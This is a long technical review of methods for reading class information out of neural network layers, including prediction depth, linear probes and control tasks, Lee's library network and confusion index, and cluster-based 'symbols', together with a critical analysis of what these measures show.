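Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, found photographs of this kind. Birds in flight against a blue sky, for example, "look like airplanes", and neighbour votes tended to put such images in the wrong class from the early layers onwards. The study's main measure is prediction depth, the first layer from which the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it:

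$$d(x) = \min\{\, l : v_m(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for all } m \ge l \,\}$$

Here $v_m(x)$ is the vote of the 30 nearest neighbours at layer $m$, with the input as layer 0, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's prediction. If the votes from the input onwards are 4, 9, 4, 9, 9 and the network predicts 9, the prediction depth is 3. The vote for 9 at layer 1 doesn't count because the vote returns to 4 at layer 2. At the softmax output, the vote differed from the network's prediction for fewer than one image in 10,000.

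Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth, the layer at which a network's answer for an image settles, in a ResNet, in a VGG-16 without its three fully connected layers, and in a network of seven hidden fully connected layers. Answers that settled early were more likely to be correct, and largely the same images settled early in networks trained from different random starting weights. VGG-16's prediction depths agreed more closely with the ResNet's than with the fully connected network's. Still, images settled at a range of depths in all three, so a network can approach its final answer gradually without changing from one layer type to another.

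For one group of 100 photographs, the vote at the ResNet's fourth layer was right 98% of the time, but the network's final answer was right only 25% of the time. Baldock and colleagues used the true labels to select these photographs, choosing ones where the votes settled on the given class early if the image was in the training set and late if it was not. The gap therefore doesn't estimate how much a readout would gain on ordinary images. Still, it shows that a readout scored against true labels can be right at a layer even when the network goes on to give a different answer.

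The training method also affects the depth at which neighbour votes settle. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer with very small, noise-free weight updates and an error measure that stops falling once an answer is correct. The votes then stayed close to those of an untrained network until the last few layers. The network was also less accurate than one trained the ordinary way (69.5% against 87.6%), so the comparison isn't like for like. But both had the same architecture, so architecture alone doesn't determine the depth at which the classes separate.

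### Better accuracy without more information

It is natural to read a rise from 64.9 to 73.4 as a sign that the later layer contains more information about the class. That is impossible. Mutual information, $I(Y;H)$, measures how much knowing the activity pattern $H$ reduces the uncertainty about the class $Y$. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, and the data processing inequality then guarantees that

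$$I(Y;H_2) \le I(Y;H_1)$$

for any layer 1 and any later layer 2. (In a ResNet, this applies to whole blocks, because some connections skip layers.) One can see why without any information theory. If $H_2 = g(H_1)$ and some readout $r$ works well on $H_2$, then a readout that first computes $g$ and then $r$ works equally well on $H_1$. With no limit on the readout, the earlier layer can always do at least as well.

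Accuracy rises because real readouts can compute only certain functions and learn from a limited number of images. A readout therefore measures format, meaning how conveniently a layer presents the class to that kind of classifier. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion, which a person recognises at once, with a printout of the image file as numbers, which contains more information but is useless to someone standing near the lion.

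A layer can improve the format of information without adding any. For example, a class might consist of images that contain exactly one of two strokes, where $s$ and $k$ are each 1 if their stroke is present and 0 otherwise. No linear classifier can pick out this class from $s$ and $k$, because if each stroke alone pushes the score over the threshold, both together push it even further. If a layer adds a unit that computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + k - 1)$, then $s + k - 2u$ is 1 when exactly one stroke is present and 0 otherwise. A linear classifier can now succeed, even though $u$ depends only on $s$ and $k$.

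The ReLU is essential here because a layer's weighted sums, whether convolutional or fully connected, can't make classes linearly separable that weren't separable already. If weights $u$ separate two classes after the weighted sums $Mx + c$, then the weights $M^\top u$ separate them equally well before. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) state theorems of this kind. In Wei and colleagues' version, weighted sums that lose no information leave separability unchanged. They then study when the non-linear step afterwards improves separability and when it undoes earlier gains. This limit on weighted sums fits the large effect of the first ReLU in Alain and Bengio's untrained network. It also means that any improvement Alain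 and Bengio measured directly after a weighted sum must reflect how well the probe learned from limited data.

### Measuring separability directly

"Linearly separable" has several meanings when there are more than two classes. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) distinguishes pairwise separability, where a linear boundary separates the digits in each of the 45 pairs, from one-against-rest separability, where a linear boundary separates each digit from the other nine together. One-against-rest separability is harder to achieve. If a ten-way linear probe makes no mistakes, the digits are pairwise separable, because subtracting the probe's weights for one digit from those for another gives a boundary between the two. The digits may still not be one-against-rest separable.

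Separability is also a yes-or-no property, and probe accuracy depends on how the experimenter trains the probe. Researchers have therefore looked for graded measures based on the activity patterns themselves. Zhang and colleagues pair every pattern from class A with every pattern from class B and subtract the B pattern from the A pattern. They then look for the plane through the origin that leaves the largest share of these differences on one side. This share is 1 when the classes are separable. Computing the largest share exactly is generally too slow, so they approximate it.

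Wei and colleagues instead require the boundary to keep every example of class A on one side and count the examples of class B that end up there too:

$$s(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest possible number of B examples on A's side}}{\text{number of A examples}}$$

With 100 examples of each digit, if the best boundary that includes all the 4s also includes seven 9s, then $s(4,9) = 0.93$. The best boundary that includes all the 9s might also include twelve 4s, which gives $s(9,4) = 0.88$. The measure is directional, like a confusion matrix. Its weakness is that a single badly written 4 can make the boundary include many 9s. Wei and colleagues could compute only a lower bound for the trained networks in their experiments, which were vision transformers, not CNNs.

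### What the readout contributes

High accuracy can come from the readout itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model, with readouts that predict each word's part of speech. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the readout has to memorise the tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

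A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe was barely more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points compared with 26.0, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

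Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises. Differences of a point or two in probe accuracy between a CNN's layers could have a similar cause.

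*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. Its readout scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but its other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper explains this discrepancy by arguing that control tasks assume a network's activity can't contain the information needed to predict random labels, but activity that identifies a word also determines the word's tag, however arbitrary the tag is.

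Control tasks don't carry over directly to digits. Words recur, so a readout can memorise a word's random tag and apply it in new sentences. Every MNIST image is different, so a readout that memorises random labels for training images can't apply them to test images. An equivalent task would need something that recurs, such as shifted copies of the same handwritten digit.

A linear probe can also memorise its training data if the layer has many units and there are few examples. With at least as many units as training images, it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested 28 layers on each of six text datasets with few examples and found the training data linearly separable in 152 of 168 cases. The risk is lower for the digit network, whose 800 values are far fewer than its 60,000 training images. It is higher for the AlexNet-type networks. Layer 5 of Zeiler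 and Fergus's network has 9,216 values, while 30 images for each of about 100 Caltech classes make only about 3,000 training images. Perfect separation of those images would be meaningless, so only accuracy on new images is informative.

Even separability that doesn't depend on memorising may not come from training. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), small fully connected networks with random weights already separated two artificial classes perfectly in both hidden layers. Separation stayed perfect through 100 rounds of training, so a probe of those layers could not detect any effect of training.

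Linear probes can also miss structure. *Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) gives the example of two classes arranged as concentric rings, which a curve can separate completely but a straight line cannot. A more flexible probe would find the rings, but it would also memorise its training data more easily. Reporting results for several probes of different flexibility, as Hewitt and Liang did, at least shows which conclusions depend on the choice of probe.

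### From readable to used

No improvement in readouts can show that the network uses what they find. The 100 photographs that the ResNet's fourth layer placed correctly and its output got wrong are one warning. Hayne and colleagues' ablations, in which probes did well on many units that AlexNet could do without, are another. Settling the matter takes an intervention, and a linear probe suggests one. If $w_4$ and $w_9$ are the probe's weights for 4 and 9, the experimenter can change the activity pattern of a 9 to

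$$h' = h + t\,(w_4 - w_9)$$

which raises the probe's score for 4 relative to 9 by $t\,\lVert w_4 - w_9\rVert^2$. The experimenter then makes $t$ just large enough for the probe to switch to 4 and runs the remaining layers on $h'$. If the network relies on what the probe reads, its answer should usually switch as well, and an equally large change in a random direction should rarely have that effect. One difficulty is that $h'$ may be a pattern that no image could produce, for instance with negative values after a ReLU.

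Activation patching avoids impossible values by copying in activity from another run of the network. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines it with probes in two language models. The probes predict which internal states from a chain of written reasoning steps will work when patched in. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To check for this, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, so they had detected something about the states other than position.

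## The library network: predicting a CNN's answers from stored patterns

The library network is designed to predict a CNN's answers, right or wrong, from the activity of several layers, taken one at a time. Lee (2019) describes the method in *Libraries of hidden layer activity patterns can lead to better understanding*, another version of the library-network paper. Unlike Papernot and McDaniel, Lee trains the readout on the CNN's answers instead of the true labels and keeps the layers' predictions separate.

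Lee assumed that an activity pattern has meaning only in comparison with other patterns. Lee also assumed that images of the same class produce similar patterns, possibly in several clusters. For example, sevens with and without a crossbar might form separate clusters. If all clusters were tight and far apart, storing one pattern from each would be enough to predict the CNN's answers.

The memory comes from *DynMat, a network that can learn after learning* (Lee, 2018), which describes a network designed to learn a new digit from a few examples without forgetting the digits it already knew. DynMat stored new examples as they arrived, so it didn't need lengthy training to add them. The library network applies the same idea to the activity of a CNN's layers.

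### Building the library

For each training image $k$, the layer under study produces an activity pattern $f^k$ (flattened if the layer is convolutional). The library network divides this pattern by its length.

Every stored pattern has its own output node, and the node's weights are the stored pattern itself. For a new image $k$, the node that stores image $s_i$ outputs

$$h_i^k = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{f_j^k}{\lVert f^k\rVert}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{f_j^{s_i}}{\lVert f^{s_i}\rVert}$$

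This is the cosine similarity between the new pattern and the stored one, and it equals 1 when the two have the same direction. (Lee's 2019 equation appears with squared lengths, but then a repeated pattern would not generally give 1, as Lee says it does. The 2018 paper divides by the plain length.)

The library network receives the training images one at a time. It adds a node for a new pattern only if the pattern's highest similarity to any stored pattern is below a threshold $\theta$. A higher threshold therefore gives a larger library.

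Libraries can become very large. In the digit network with 20 and 50 filters, the first convolutional layer outputs 11,520 values. A threshold high enough to store all 60,000 training images would give a library of 691 million numbers, while the CNN itself has only 431,080 parameters. Lee proposed using small random samples of a layer's units to make future libraries smaller.

DynMat compared each new example only with stored examples of the same class, so it could store a 4 and a 9 that looked almost identical. The library network compares each new pattern with the whole library, so it doesn't store a 9 whose pattern is nearly the same as a stored 4's. That 9 can then affect later predictions only by changing how the stored patterns connect to the answers.

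### From similarities to a predicted answer

Once the library is complete, Lee adds one prediction node per class and connects it to every stored pattern. A Hebbian rule sets these connections, which means that a connection grows when the nodes at both ends are active together. This takes one pass through the training images and no gradual error correction:

$$W_{mn} = \sum_k g(h_n^k)\,O_m^k, \qquad g(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1-x}{0.01}\right)$$

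Here $W_{mn}$ connects stored pattern $n$ to class $m$. The target $O_m^k$ is +1 if the CNN's answer for image $k$ was $m$ and −1 otherwise. The function $g$, called a kernel, determines how much each training image counts.

The kernel is extremely narrow. An image whose pattern is identical to the stored one contributes 1, but the contribution falls to 0.37 at a similarity of 0.99, 0.0067 at 0.95 and 0.000045 at 0.90. About 22,000 images at a similarity of 0.90 would together contribute as much as the stored image itself. With a threshold of 0.65, which Lee used for some of the analyses, a training image can therefore be too similar to a stored pattern to enter the library but too different to have much influence on the connections. The number of such images depends on how tightly the layer's patterns cluster.

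To predict the CNN's answer for a test image, the library network finds the most similar stored patterns and adds up their connections, weighted by similarity. In the MNIST experiment it used the top three:

$$P_m^k = \sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top 3}} W_{ma}\,h_a^k$$

The class with the highest $P_m^k$ is the prediction. For the larger network described below, Lee used the top eight.

The targets of −1 make no difference to which class wins. Let $A_{mn}$ be the sum of $g(h_n^k)$ over the images that the CNN assigned to class $m$, and $T_n$ the same sum over all images. Then $W_{mn} = 2A_{mn} - T_n$, and so

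$$P_m^k = 2\sum_a A_{ma}h_a^k - \sum_a T_a h_a^k$$

The second sum is the same for every class, so targets of 1 and 0 would rank the classes in the same order. The values themselves would change, however, and Lee's confusion index is calculated from them.

### A small example

Take a layer with only two units, a threshold of 0.9 and four training images that the CNN calls either 4 or 9.

| Image | Layer output | Normalised | CNN's answer | Highest similarity to the library | Stored |
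|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | – | As A |
| 2 | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 9 | 0.80 (A) | As B |
| 3 | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | 9 | 0.60 (B) | As C |
| 4 | (3, 3) | (0.71, 0.71) | 4 | 0.99 (B) | No |

Each stored image adds +1 to its own pattern's connection with the CNN's answer and −1 to the connection with the other digit. Image 4 isn't in the library, but it is close enough to B to have a kernel value of 0.37 with it. All other kernel values are practically zero. The connections to the digit 4 are +1 for A, −1 + 0.37 = −0.63 for B, and −1 for C. The connections to the digit 9 are the same with opposite signs.

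Suppose a test image gives the output (24, 7), which normalises to (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity is 0.96 to A, 0.94 to B and 0.28 to C. The prediction values are

$$P_4 = 0.96 \times 1 + 0.94 \times (-0.63) + 0.28 \times (-1) \approx 0.09$$

and $P_9 \approx -0.09$, so the library network predicts a narrow 4.

Adding a fifth training image with the same pattern as C and the answer 9 doubles C's connections to −2 and +2. $P_4$ falls to about −0.19, and the prediction changes to 9, even though A is still the test image's nearest neighbour. Stored patterns with many near-copies in the training set thus have more influence than isolated ones, even when they are less similar to the test image. In a library with hundreds of patterns, the third-closest would usually be much closer than C is here, but near-copies would still have this effect.

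The order of the training images also affects which patterns are stored. If image 4 came before image 2, the library network would store (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0.8, 0.6), and this pattern would have a connection of +0.63 to the digit 4. With the original four images, $P_4$ would be about 1.2 instead of 0.09. Two libraries built from the same images and the same CNN can therefore give different predictions in borderline cases, the cases that matter most when a CNN makes few mistakes.

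### Results on handwritten digits

Lee first tested the method on the small MNIST network, building one library for each of its four layers. The libraries reliably predicted the CNN's answers on test images, especially with high thresholds. At these thresholds, libraries for later layers did better than those for earlier layers, which agrees with what Alain and Bengio found with linear probes. Lee's paper plots the accuracies as curves and gives no percentages in the text.

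Lee then took each library's three best digits and counted the prediction as correct if the CNN's answer was among them. Accuracy rose sharply. Some of that rise is automatic, since three different random guesses out of ten include the right digit 30% of the time and one guess only 10%. But the rise also means that when a library's first choice was wrong, the CNN's answer was often its second or third, so those choices contain information that first-choice accuracy leaves out.

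Lee's account of library sizes is contradictory. Lee writes that earlier layers have larger libraries than later ones at the same threshold, and concludes that patterns become more alike as information moves through the network. But the same sentence gives the first fully connected layer, the third of the four layers, as the example with the largest library. Lee later describes patterns becoming gradually more similar with depth again, so the example may have been meant to name the first convolutional layer.

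Library size affects how to interpret the accuracies. If earlier layers have larger libraries, the later layers predict the CNN's answers better despite having fewer stored patterns. If the first fully connected layer has the largest library, part of its advantage over the convolutional layers could come from the extra patterns.

Even a clear decline in library size would have more than one explanation. The similarity measure compares two patterns unit by unit, and each unit in a convolutional layer belongs to one position. If a feature map has a single active unit and the image shifts so that the neighbouring unit responds instead, the similarity between the two maps is 0, even though the layer has found the same feature. Pooling makes later layers less sensitive to such shifts, so earlier layers may need larger libraries simply because the writing varies in position.

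The library network's high accuracy in the late layers is to be expected, because looking up the nearest training pattern also works well there. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) reports how often the single nearest training pattern had the same label as the network's answer. At the last layer, this share was close to 1 on MNIST and about 0.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

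The early layers' scores need to be compared with scores from raw pixels. In 2018, Lee trained a small network only on similarities to stored pixel images, and it could reliably tell 0 from 1. That is an easy pair, but it shows that similarities to stored examples can identify some digits without a CNN. The 2019 experiment has no library for raw pixels or for an untrained copy of the CNN, so we can't tell from it how much the trained convolutional layers contributed to their scores.

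### Results on ResNet44

Lee's second test used a 44-layer ResNet pretrained on CIFAR-10. (The paper gives 500 training images per class, which is the figure for the related CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 5,000.) Lee divided the network into five parts instead of building a library for every layer. The parts were the first convolutional layer, three composite blocks of many layers each, and the final fully connected layer.

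The parts differed so much in how similar their patterns were that no single set of thresholds suited them all. Lee chose eight thresholds for each part, within these ranges:

| Part of ResNet44 | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Composite block 1 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Composite block 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Composite block 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
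| Fully connected layer | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The libraries predicted the ResNet's answers less accurately than the MNIST network's, but Lee still considered the predictions reliable. Lee also found that the layers' predictions agreed less on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

Lee reported that patterns were more alike in the first composite block than in any other part of the network, whereas in the MNIST network similarity had increased gradually with depth. Lee inferred that this block mainly makes the first layer's varied patterns more uniform, and that the later parts then sort them into clusters by class.

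Lee's thresholds support only part of the comparison. A lower threshold makes a library smaller, so if the first composite block had a smaller library than the second and third blocks despite its higher thresholds, its patterns were more alike by this measure. The same holds for the first convolutional layer. But the fully connected layer's thresholds were all higher than the first composite block's, so a larger library for the fully connected layer wouldn't show that its patterns were less alike.

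Cosine similarity also depends on average activity. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding 1 to every value gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8, although the difference between the two patterns is unchanged. Lee's library networks received the blocks' outputs after batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activity by learned amounts. The jump in similarity from the first convolutional layer to the first composite block may therefore partly reflect a change in average activity rather than in how the network represents the photographs.

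More uniform patterns could also be a side effect of some other computation. Testing Lee's interpretation would require making the first block's outputs less uniform while preserving their information about the image, then checking whether the later blocks still sorted them correctly. Even if Lee is right, the layers that make patterns uniform and those that sort them are both convolutional, since the composite blocks contain no fully connected layers.

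### Clusters in larger networks

Five years later, Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, returned to the idea that a limited set of typical patterns can predict a network's answers. They studied five networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They also studied a ResNet50 trained to recognise cat and dog breeds. For the ImageNet networks, they used photographs from 78 classes, with 200 training images per class.

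A photograph of a lion may also show grass and trees, so Lee and Vijayan first used a segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects, to locate the lion. They then reduced the activity at that location in each feature map to a 3 × 3 grid. The values at one grid position across all the feature maps form an activity vector. The last block of ResNet18 has 512 feature maps, so it yields nine vectors of 512 values for each located object.

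Lee and Vijayan discarded vectors with little activity, compressed the rest to three numbers each and sorted them into at most 1,000 clusters. They call each cluster a "symbol", meaning an internal code that need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. They then counted how often each cluster occurred with each class. To classify a test image, they assigned each of its nine vectors to the nearest cluster, turned that cluster's counts into class probabilities with a softmax, and averaged the nine sets of probabilities.

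In practice, applying a softmax to raw counts puts almost all of each vector's vote on one class. If a cluster occurred 30 times with lions and 25 times with lynxes, the softmax makes "lion" $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as "lynx", although the counts differ by only a fifth.

For ResNet18, Lee and Vijayan also fixed the number of clusters in advance and measured how often the method named the correct class:

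| Block of ResNet18 | 500 clusters | 1,000 clusters | 2,500 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 43.1% | 47.2% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 80.5% | 81.9% |

Random guessing among 78 classes would be right 1.3% of the time. Accuracy depended little on the number of clusters but rose sharply with depth, mostly in the last two blocks. For the other networks, it also reached around 80% at the last measured layer and was much lower at earlier ones. The clusters predicted the networks' own answers as well as the true classes, but Lee and Vijayan concluded only that networks could be using them.

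These percentages may be somewhat inflated. The procedure for locating objects kept an image region only if the network, shown just that region, gave its original answer again in at least one of several crops. Photographs that were ambiguous to the network were therefore more likely to be excluded.

All four ResNet18 blocks are convolutional, so the rise from 22% to about 81% happened before the network's only fully connected layer. Each vector came from a single grid position, so the method did not need to compare positions to predict the class. A vector may still contain information from a wide area of the image, though, because receptive fields are large late in a deep network.

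Lee and Vijayan found slightly fewer clusters in early layers than in late ones and concluded that activity becomes less uniform with depth, the opposite of Lee's MNIST result. Their evidence is weak. In ResNet18, the count fell from 960 to 940 between the first two blocks and then reached the limit of 1,000 in the last two, so it can't show any further change. They also noted that many clusters were redundant and could be merged. Both results could still be correct, because Lee and Vijayan counted clusters among vectors from single locations, while Lee counted dissimilar patterns across a whole layer.

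Lee and Vijayan made adversarial images by altering photographs so that the networks' accuracy dropped, but the clusters in the last measured layer still predicted the original classes accurately. The correct label guided the search for the object and only 78 classes were available, which made these predictions easier. Still, the clusters often predicted a different class from the network, so the network's answer must have depended on details of the activity that the clusters leave out.

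Lee and Vijayan take the same basic approach as the library network, although they do not cite it. They group similar activity, link the groups to answers by simple counting, and compare the resulting predictions across layers. They use vectors from single locations instead of whole-layer patterns, and cluster centres instead of stored examples. They also leave out the fully connected layers, even for VGG19, which has three, and do not use the confusion index, the measure from which Lee had inferred what convolutional and fully connected layers do.

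## From layer-by-layer confusion to roles

Lee's library networks let us compare what different layers' activity predicts for the same images. Suppose the second convolutional layer's library network comes close to classifying a 9 as a 4, and the first fully connected layer's library network does not. The fully connected layer might then seem to be what tells the two digits apart. Lee turned this idea into a measure, the confusion index, and used it to assign every layer a role.

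### The confusion index

For an image of digit $d_1$ and a wrong digit $d_2$, the index is

$$CI(d_1,d_2) = \left\langle \frac{\exp(P_{d_2}^k)}{\exp(P_{d_1}^k)} \right\rangle_k$$

where the $P$ are the library network's prediction values. The angle brackets stand for the mean over images $k$ of digit $d_1$, but only those that the library network identified correctly. On such images $P_{d_1}$ is the highest value, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. A ratio near 1 means that the wrong digit almost won. In the two-unit example, where the library network narrowly chose 4 with prediction values of about 0.09 and −0.09, the ratio of 9 to 4 is 0.84.

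The index isn't a probability, although Lee describes it as an estimate of the probability that the library network misidentifies $d_1$ as $d_2$. The ratio equals the ratio of two softmax outputs, but the Hebbian rule doesn't adjust the prediction values to make these outputs match how often the library network is wrong. The mean also excludes every image that the library network got wrong, so it includes no actual misidentifications.

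An ordinary confusion matrix counts only those misidentifications, so it and the index can give opposite results. Suppose one layer's library network identifies 95 of 100 nines by a wide margin and calls the other five 4s. The counted confusion is 5%, but the index is nearly zero. If another layer's library network identifies all 100 nines, each by a narrow margin with a ratio of 0.20, the counted confusion is zero and the index is 0.20.

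Dropping the errors also affects comparisons between layers. The library networks for early layers make more mistakes, so the mean leaves out more of their hardest images. This should make the early layers look less confused than they are and weaken the pattern Lee found. Lee does not say whether the images came from the training set or the test set. Training images would probably give lower values, because they were used to set the connections that produce the predictions.

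### The digit 9

Lee calculated the index for every pair of digits and drew the results as one coloured ten-by-ten matrix per layer. With a similarity threshold of 0.65, the row for 9 had high values in the first convolutional layer, fairly high values in the second, and lower values in the first fully connected layer. But when the image showed a 4 and the wrong digit was 9, the index stayed high in all three layers. Lee left out the last layer because its values were extremely low. Raising the threshold to 0.75 gave the same pattern.

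Lee then proposed what each layer does. The first convolutional layer detects the necessary visual features, and the second amplifies the differences among them. The two fully connected layers use global features, such as where the detected features are, to make the decision. Lee's reasoning depends on four claims:

1. The index measures how much a layer leaves undecided.
2. Confusion over 9 falls at the first fully connected layer.
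3. The convolutional layers have trouble with 9 because it shares local features with other digits.
4. Convolutional units depend on small regions of the image, while fully connected units depend on all of it.

Lee concluded that training may optimise convolutional layers to identify local features and fully connected layers to use the relative locations of those features. Lee wrote only that the results "support the possibility" of this division.

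Two of the proposed roles have even weaker support than this argument. The index compares digits, not features, so it can't show that the second convolutional layer amplifies differences among features. Lee's only evidence about the last layer, which computes the final scores, is that its values were too low to display, and that is compatible with almost any role.

### Undecided images or loose clusters

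Lee's paper contains no worked values of the index, but they follow from its equations. Let $A_{m,a}$ again be the kernel-weighted count of training images that the CNN assigned to digit $m$, which in practice includes only near-copies of stored pattern $a$. For one image of a 9, with similarities $h_a$ to the three closest stored patterns, the ratio of 4 to 9 is

$$\frac{\exp(P_4)}{\exp(P_9)} = \exp\Big(-2\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top 3}} h_a\,(A_{9,a} - A_{4,a})\Big)$$

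The exponent contains the number of near-copies, not the share of them that are 9s. A stored pattern without near-copies has a count of 1 for its own digit, because it is a training image itself. Nine exact copies, or about 24 images at a similarity of 0.99, would raise the count to 10. The following values assume a similarity of 0.8 to each of the three stored patterns.

| Digits of the three stored patterns | Count per pattern | $P_9 - P_4$ | Ratio of 4 to 9 |
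|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.008 |
| 9, 9, 7 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 9, 9, 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 10 | 48 | about $10^{-21}$ |
| 9, 9, 4 | 10 | 16 | about $10^{-7}$ |

With isolated patterns, the ratio rises, as it should, from 0.008 to 0.20 when one of the three patterns is a 4. But the number of near-copies has a far larger effect. In the last row, one of the three patterns belongs to the wrong digit, yet the ratio is tens of thousands of times lower than in the first row, where the vote is unanimous. A layer whose activity patterns form tight clusters can therefore have a lower index than one with loose clusters, even if its stored patterns are more mixed.

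The colour scale in Lee's matrices for the lower threshold ends at 0.014. Three isolated patterns of the correct digit give this value at a similarity of about 0.71, so a cell at the top of the scale doesn't require any stored pattern of the wrong digit. At a threshold of 0.65, any two stored patterns have a similarity below 0.65, so one image's similarities to three of them can add up to at most $\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.65} \approx 2.63$. If all three are isolated, the ratio can't be lower than about 0.005, so a value well below that can only come from patterns with near-copies.

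A higher threshold also lowers the index. With more patterns in the library, an image's closest stored patterns are usually more similar to it. If those similarities rise by 0.1 and nothing else changes, a unanimous vote from isolated patterns gives a ratio $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$ times as large. Lee's colour scale for the higher threshold ends at 0.007, half the 0.014 for the lower one. This is weak evidence, because the scales may not end at the largest values in the matrices, but it is what one would expect if similarity explained the lower values.

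Very different sets of images can also produce the same mean. If the mean is 0.014, every 9 might have a ratio of 0.014, which would point to loose clusters. Or 7% of them might have a ratio of 0.20 while the rest are close to zero, which would point to a minority of ambiguous digits. A histogram of the ratios would distinguish these cases.

The pattern along a row would also help distinguish loose clusters from real confusion between digits. When all three stored patterns are 9s, the prediction values for the other nine digits are identical, and loose clusters raise the whole row by the same amount. If 9s resemble 4s in a layer, the cell for 4 should stand out. Lee says the convolutional layers have difficulty telling 9 from "others", which fits loose clusters at least as well as it fits a resemblance to particular digits. The high value for a 4 with 9 as the wrong digit is better evidence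 of real confusion, because it concerns a single pair of digits, which people also find similar.

One remedy would be to divide each stored pattern's connections by its total number of near-copies before calculating the index. The table's values for a count of 10 would then match those for a count of 1. Counting errors, as an ordinary confusion matrix does, would also avoid the problem, though on MNIST there might be few errors to count in the later layers.

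Even a measure based on shares wouldn't necessarily show what a layer leaves undecided. Baldock and colleagues followed the 100 easiest photographs through a ResNet, measuring at each layer the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that voted for the correct class. The majority was right at every layer from the input onwards, but its share kept growing with depth, so the later layers were increasing the margin of votes that were already correct.

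### Depth without a change of layer type

If the index mostly tracks how tightly patterns cluster, a fall at the first fully connected layer is unsurprising, because clusters usually tighten with depth. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) measures this at each layer $l$ with the ratio

$$D_l = \frac{\text{spread of the patterns within classes}}{\text{spread of the class averages}}$$

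calculated over the training data. In its experiments the ratio shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one layer to the next, both in networks with ReLUs and in purely linear ones. The linear case is especially relevant, since layers of weighted sums can't resolve a confusion that a linear classifier couldn't have resolved on the input. The clusters tighten all the same.

Class clusters can tighten without training on labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) measures how narrow each layer's class clusters are relative to the distances between them, and finds steady improvement with depth on MNIST. It also tests deep belief networks, which learn to model the images layer by layer, without labels. On MNIST, their class clusters continue to separate for tens of layers.

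Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, measured the same kind of progress in another way. At each layer they computed how similar every pair of images was, extracted the $d$ main directions of variation from those similarities, and fitted a simple classifier to them. A layer represents the task well if the classifier makes few errors with a small $d$. The representation improved from layer to layer, and the network's structure controlled how fast. By this account, the improvement happens across all the layers, so a drop at one layer isn't enough to show that the layer has a distinct role.

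In Lee's digit network, the fully connected layers are also the deepest, so any measure that falls steadily with depth will be lower in them. Separating the effects of depth and layer type requires a network with only one layer type. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) examines a six-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. The paper sorts each layer's activity patterns into clusters and measures the distances between the cluster centres. From the third layer onwards, clusters dominated by the same class become visibly more similar to each other. Class structure can therefore emerge midway through a network that has no convolutional layers.

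In a 20-layer ResNet, by contrast, the same paper finds that clusters remain diverse up to the last convolutional layers, even where the receptive fields cover the whole image. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the ResNet's clusters describe activity at single positions, while the other network's describe entire layers. The paper concludes that the ResNet classifies an image from several dissimilar class-related patterns that occur simultaneously in different places. A readout that compares whole layers, like Lee's, might find tighter clusters than one that compares single positions.

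For convolutional layers, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, provide the counted confusion matrices that Lee's study lacks. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and fitted linear probes to the output of each of its four groups of convolutional layers. They trained one set of probes on the true labels and another on the network's answers, then recorded how often the probes mistook each class for each other class in new images. At the end of training, probes on the early groups confused more classes than those on the last group. All four groups are convolutional, so confusion declined without any hidden fully connected layer.

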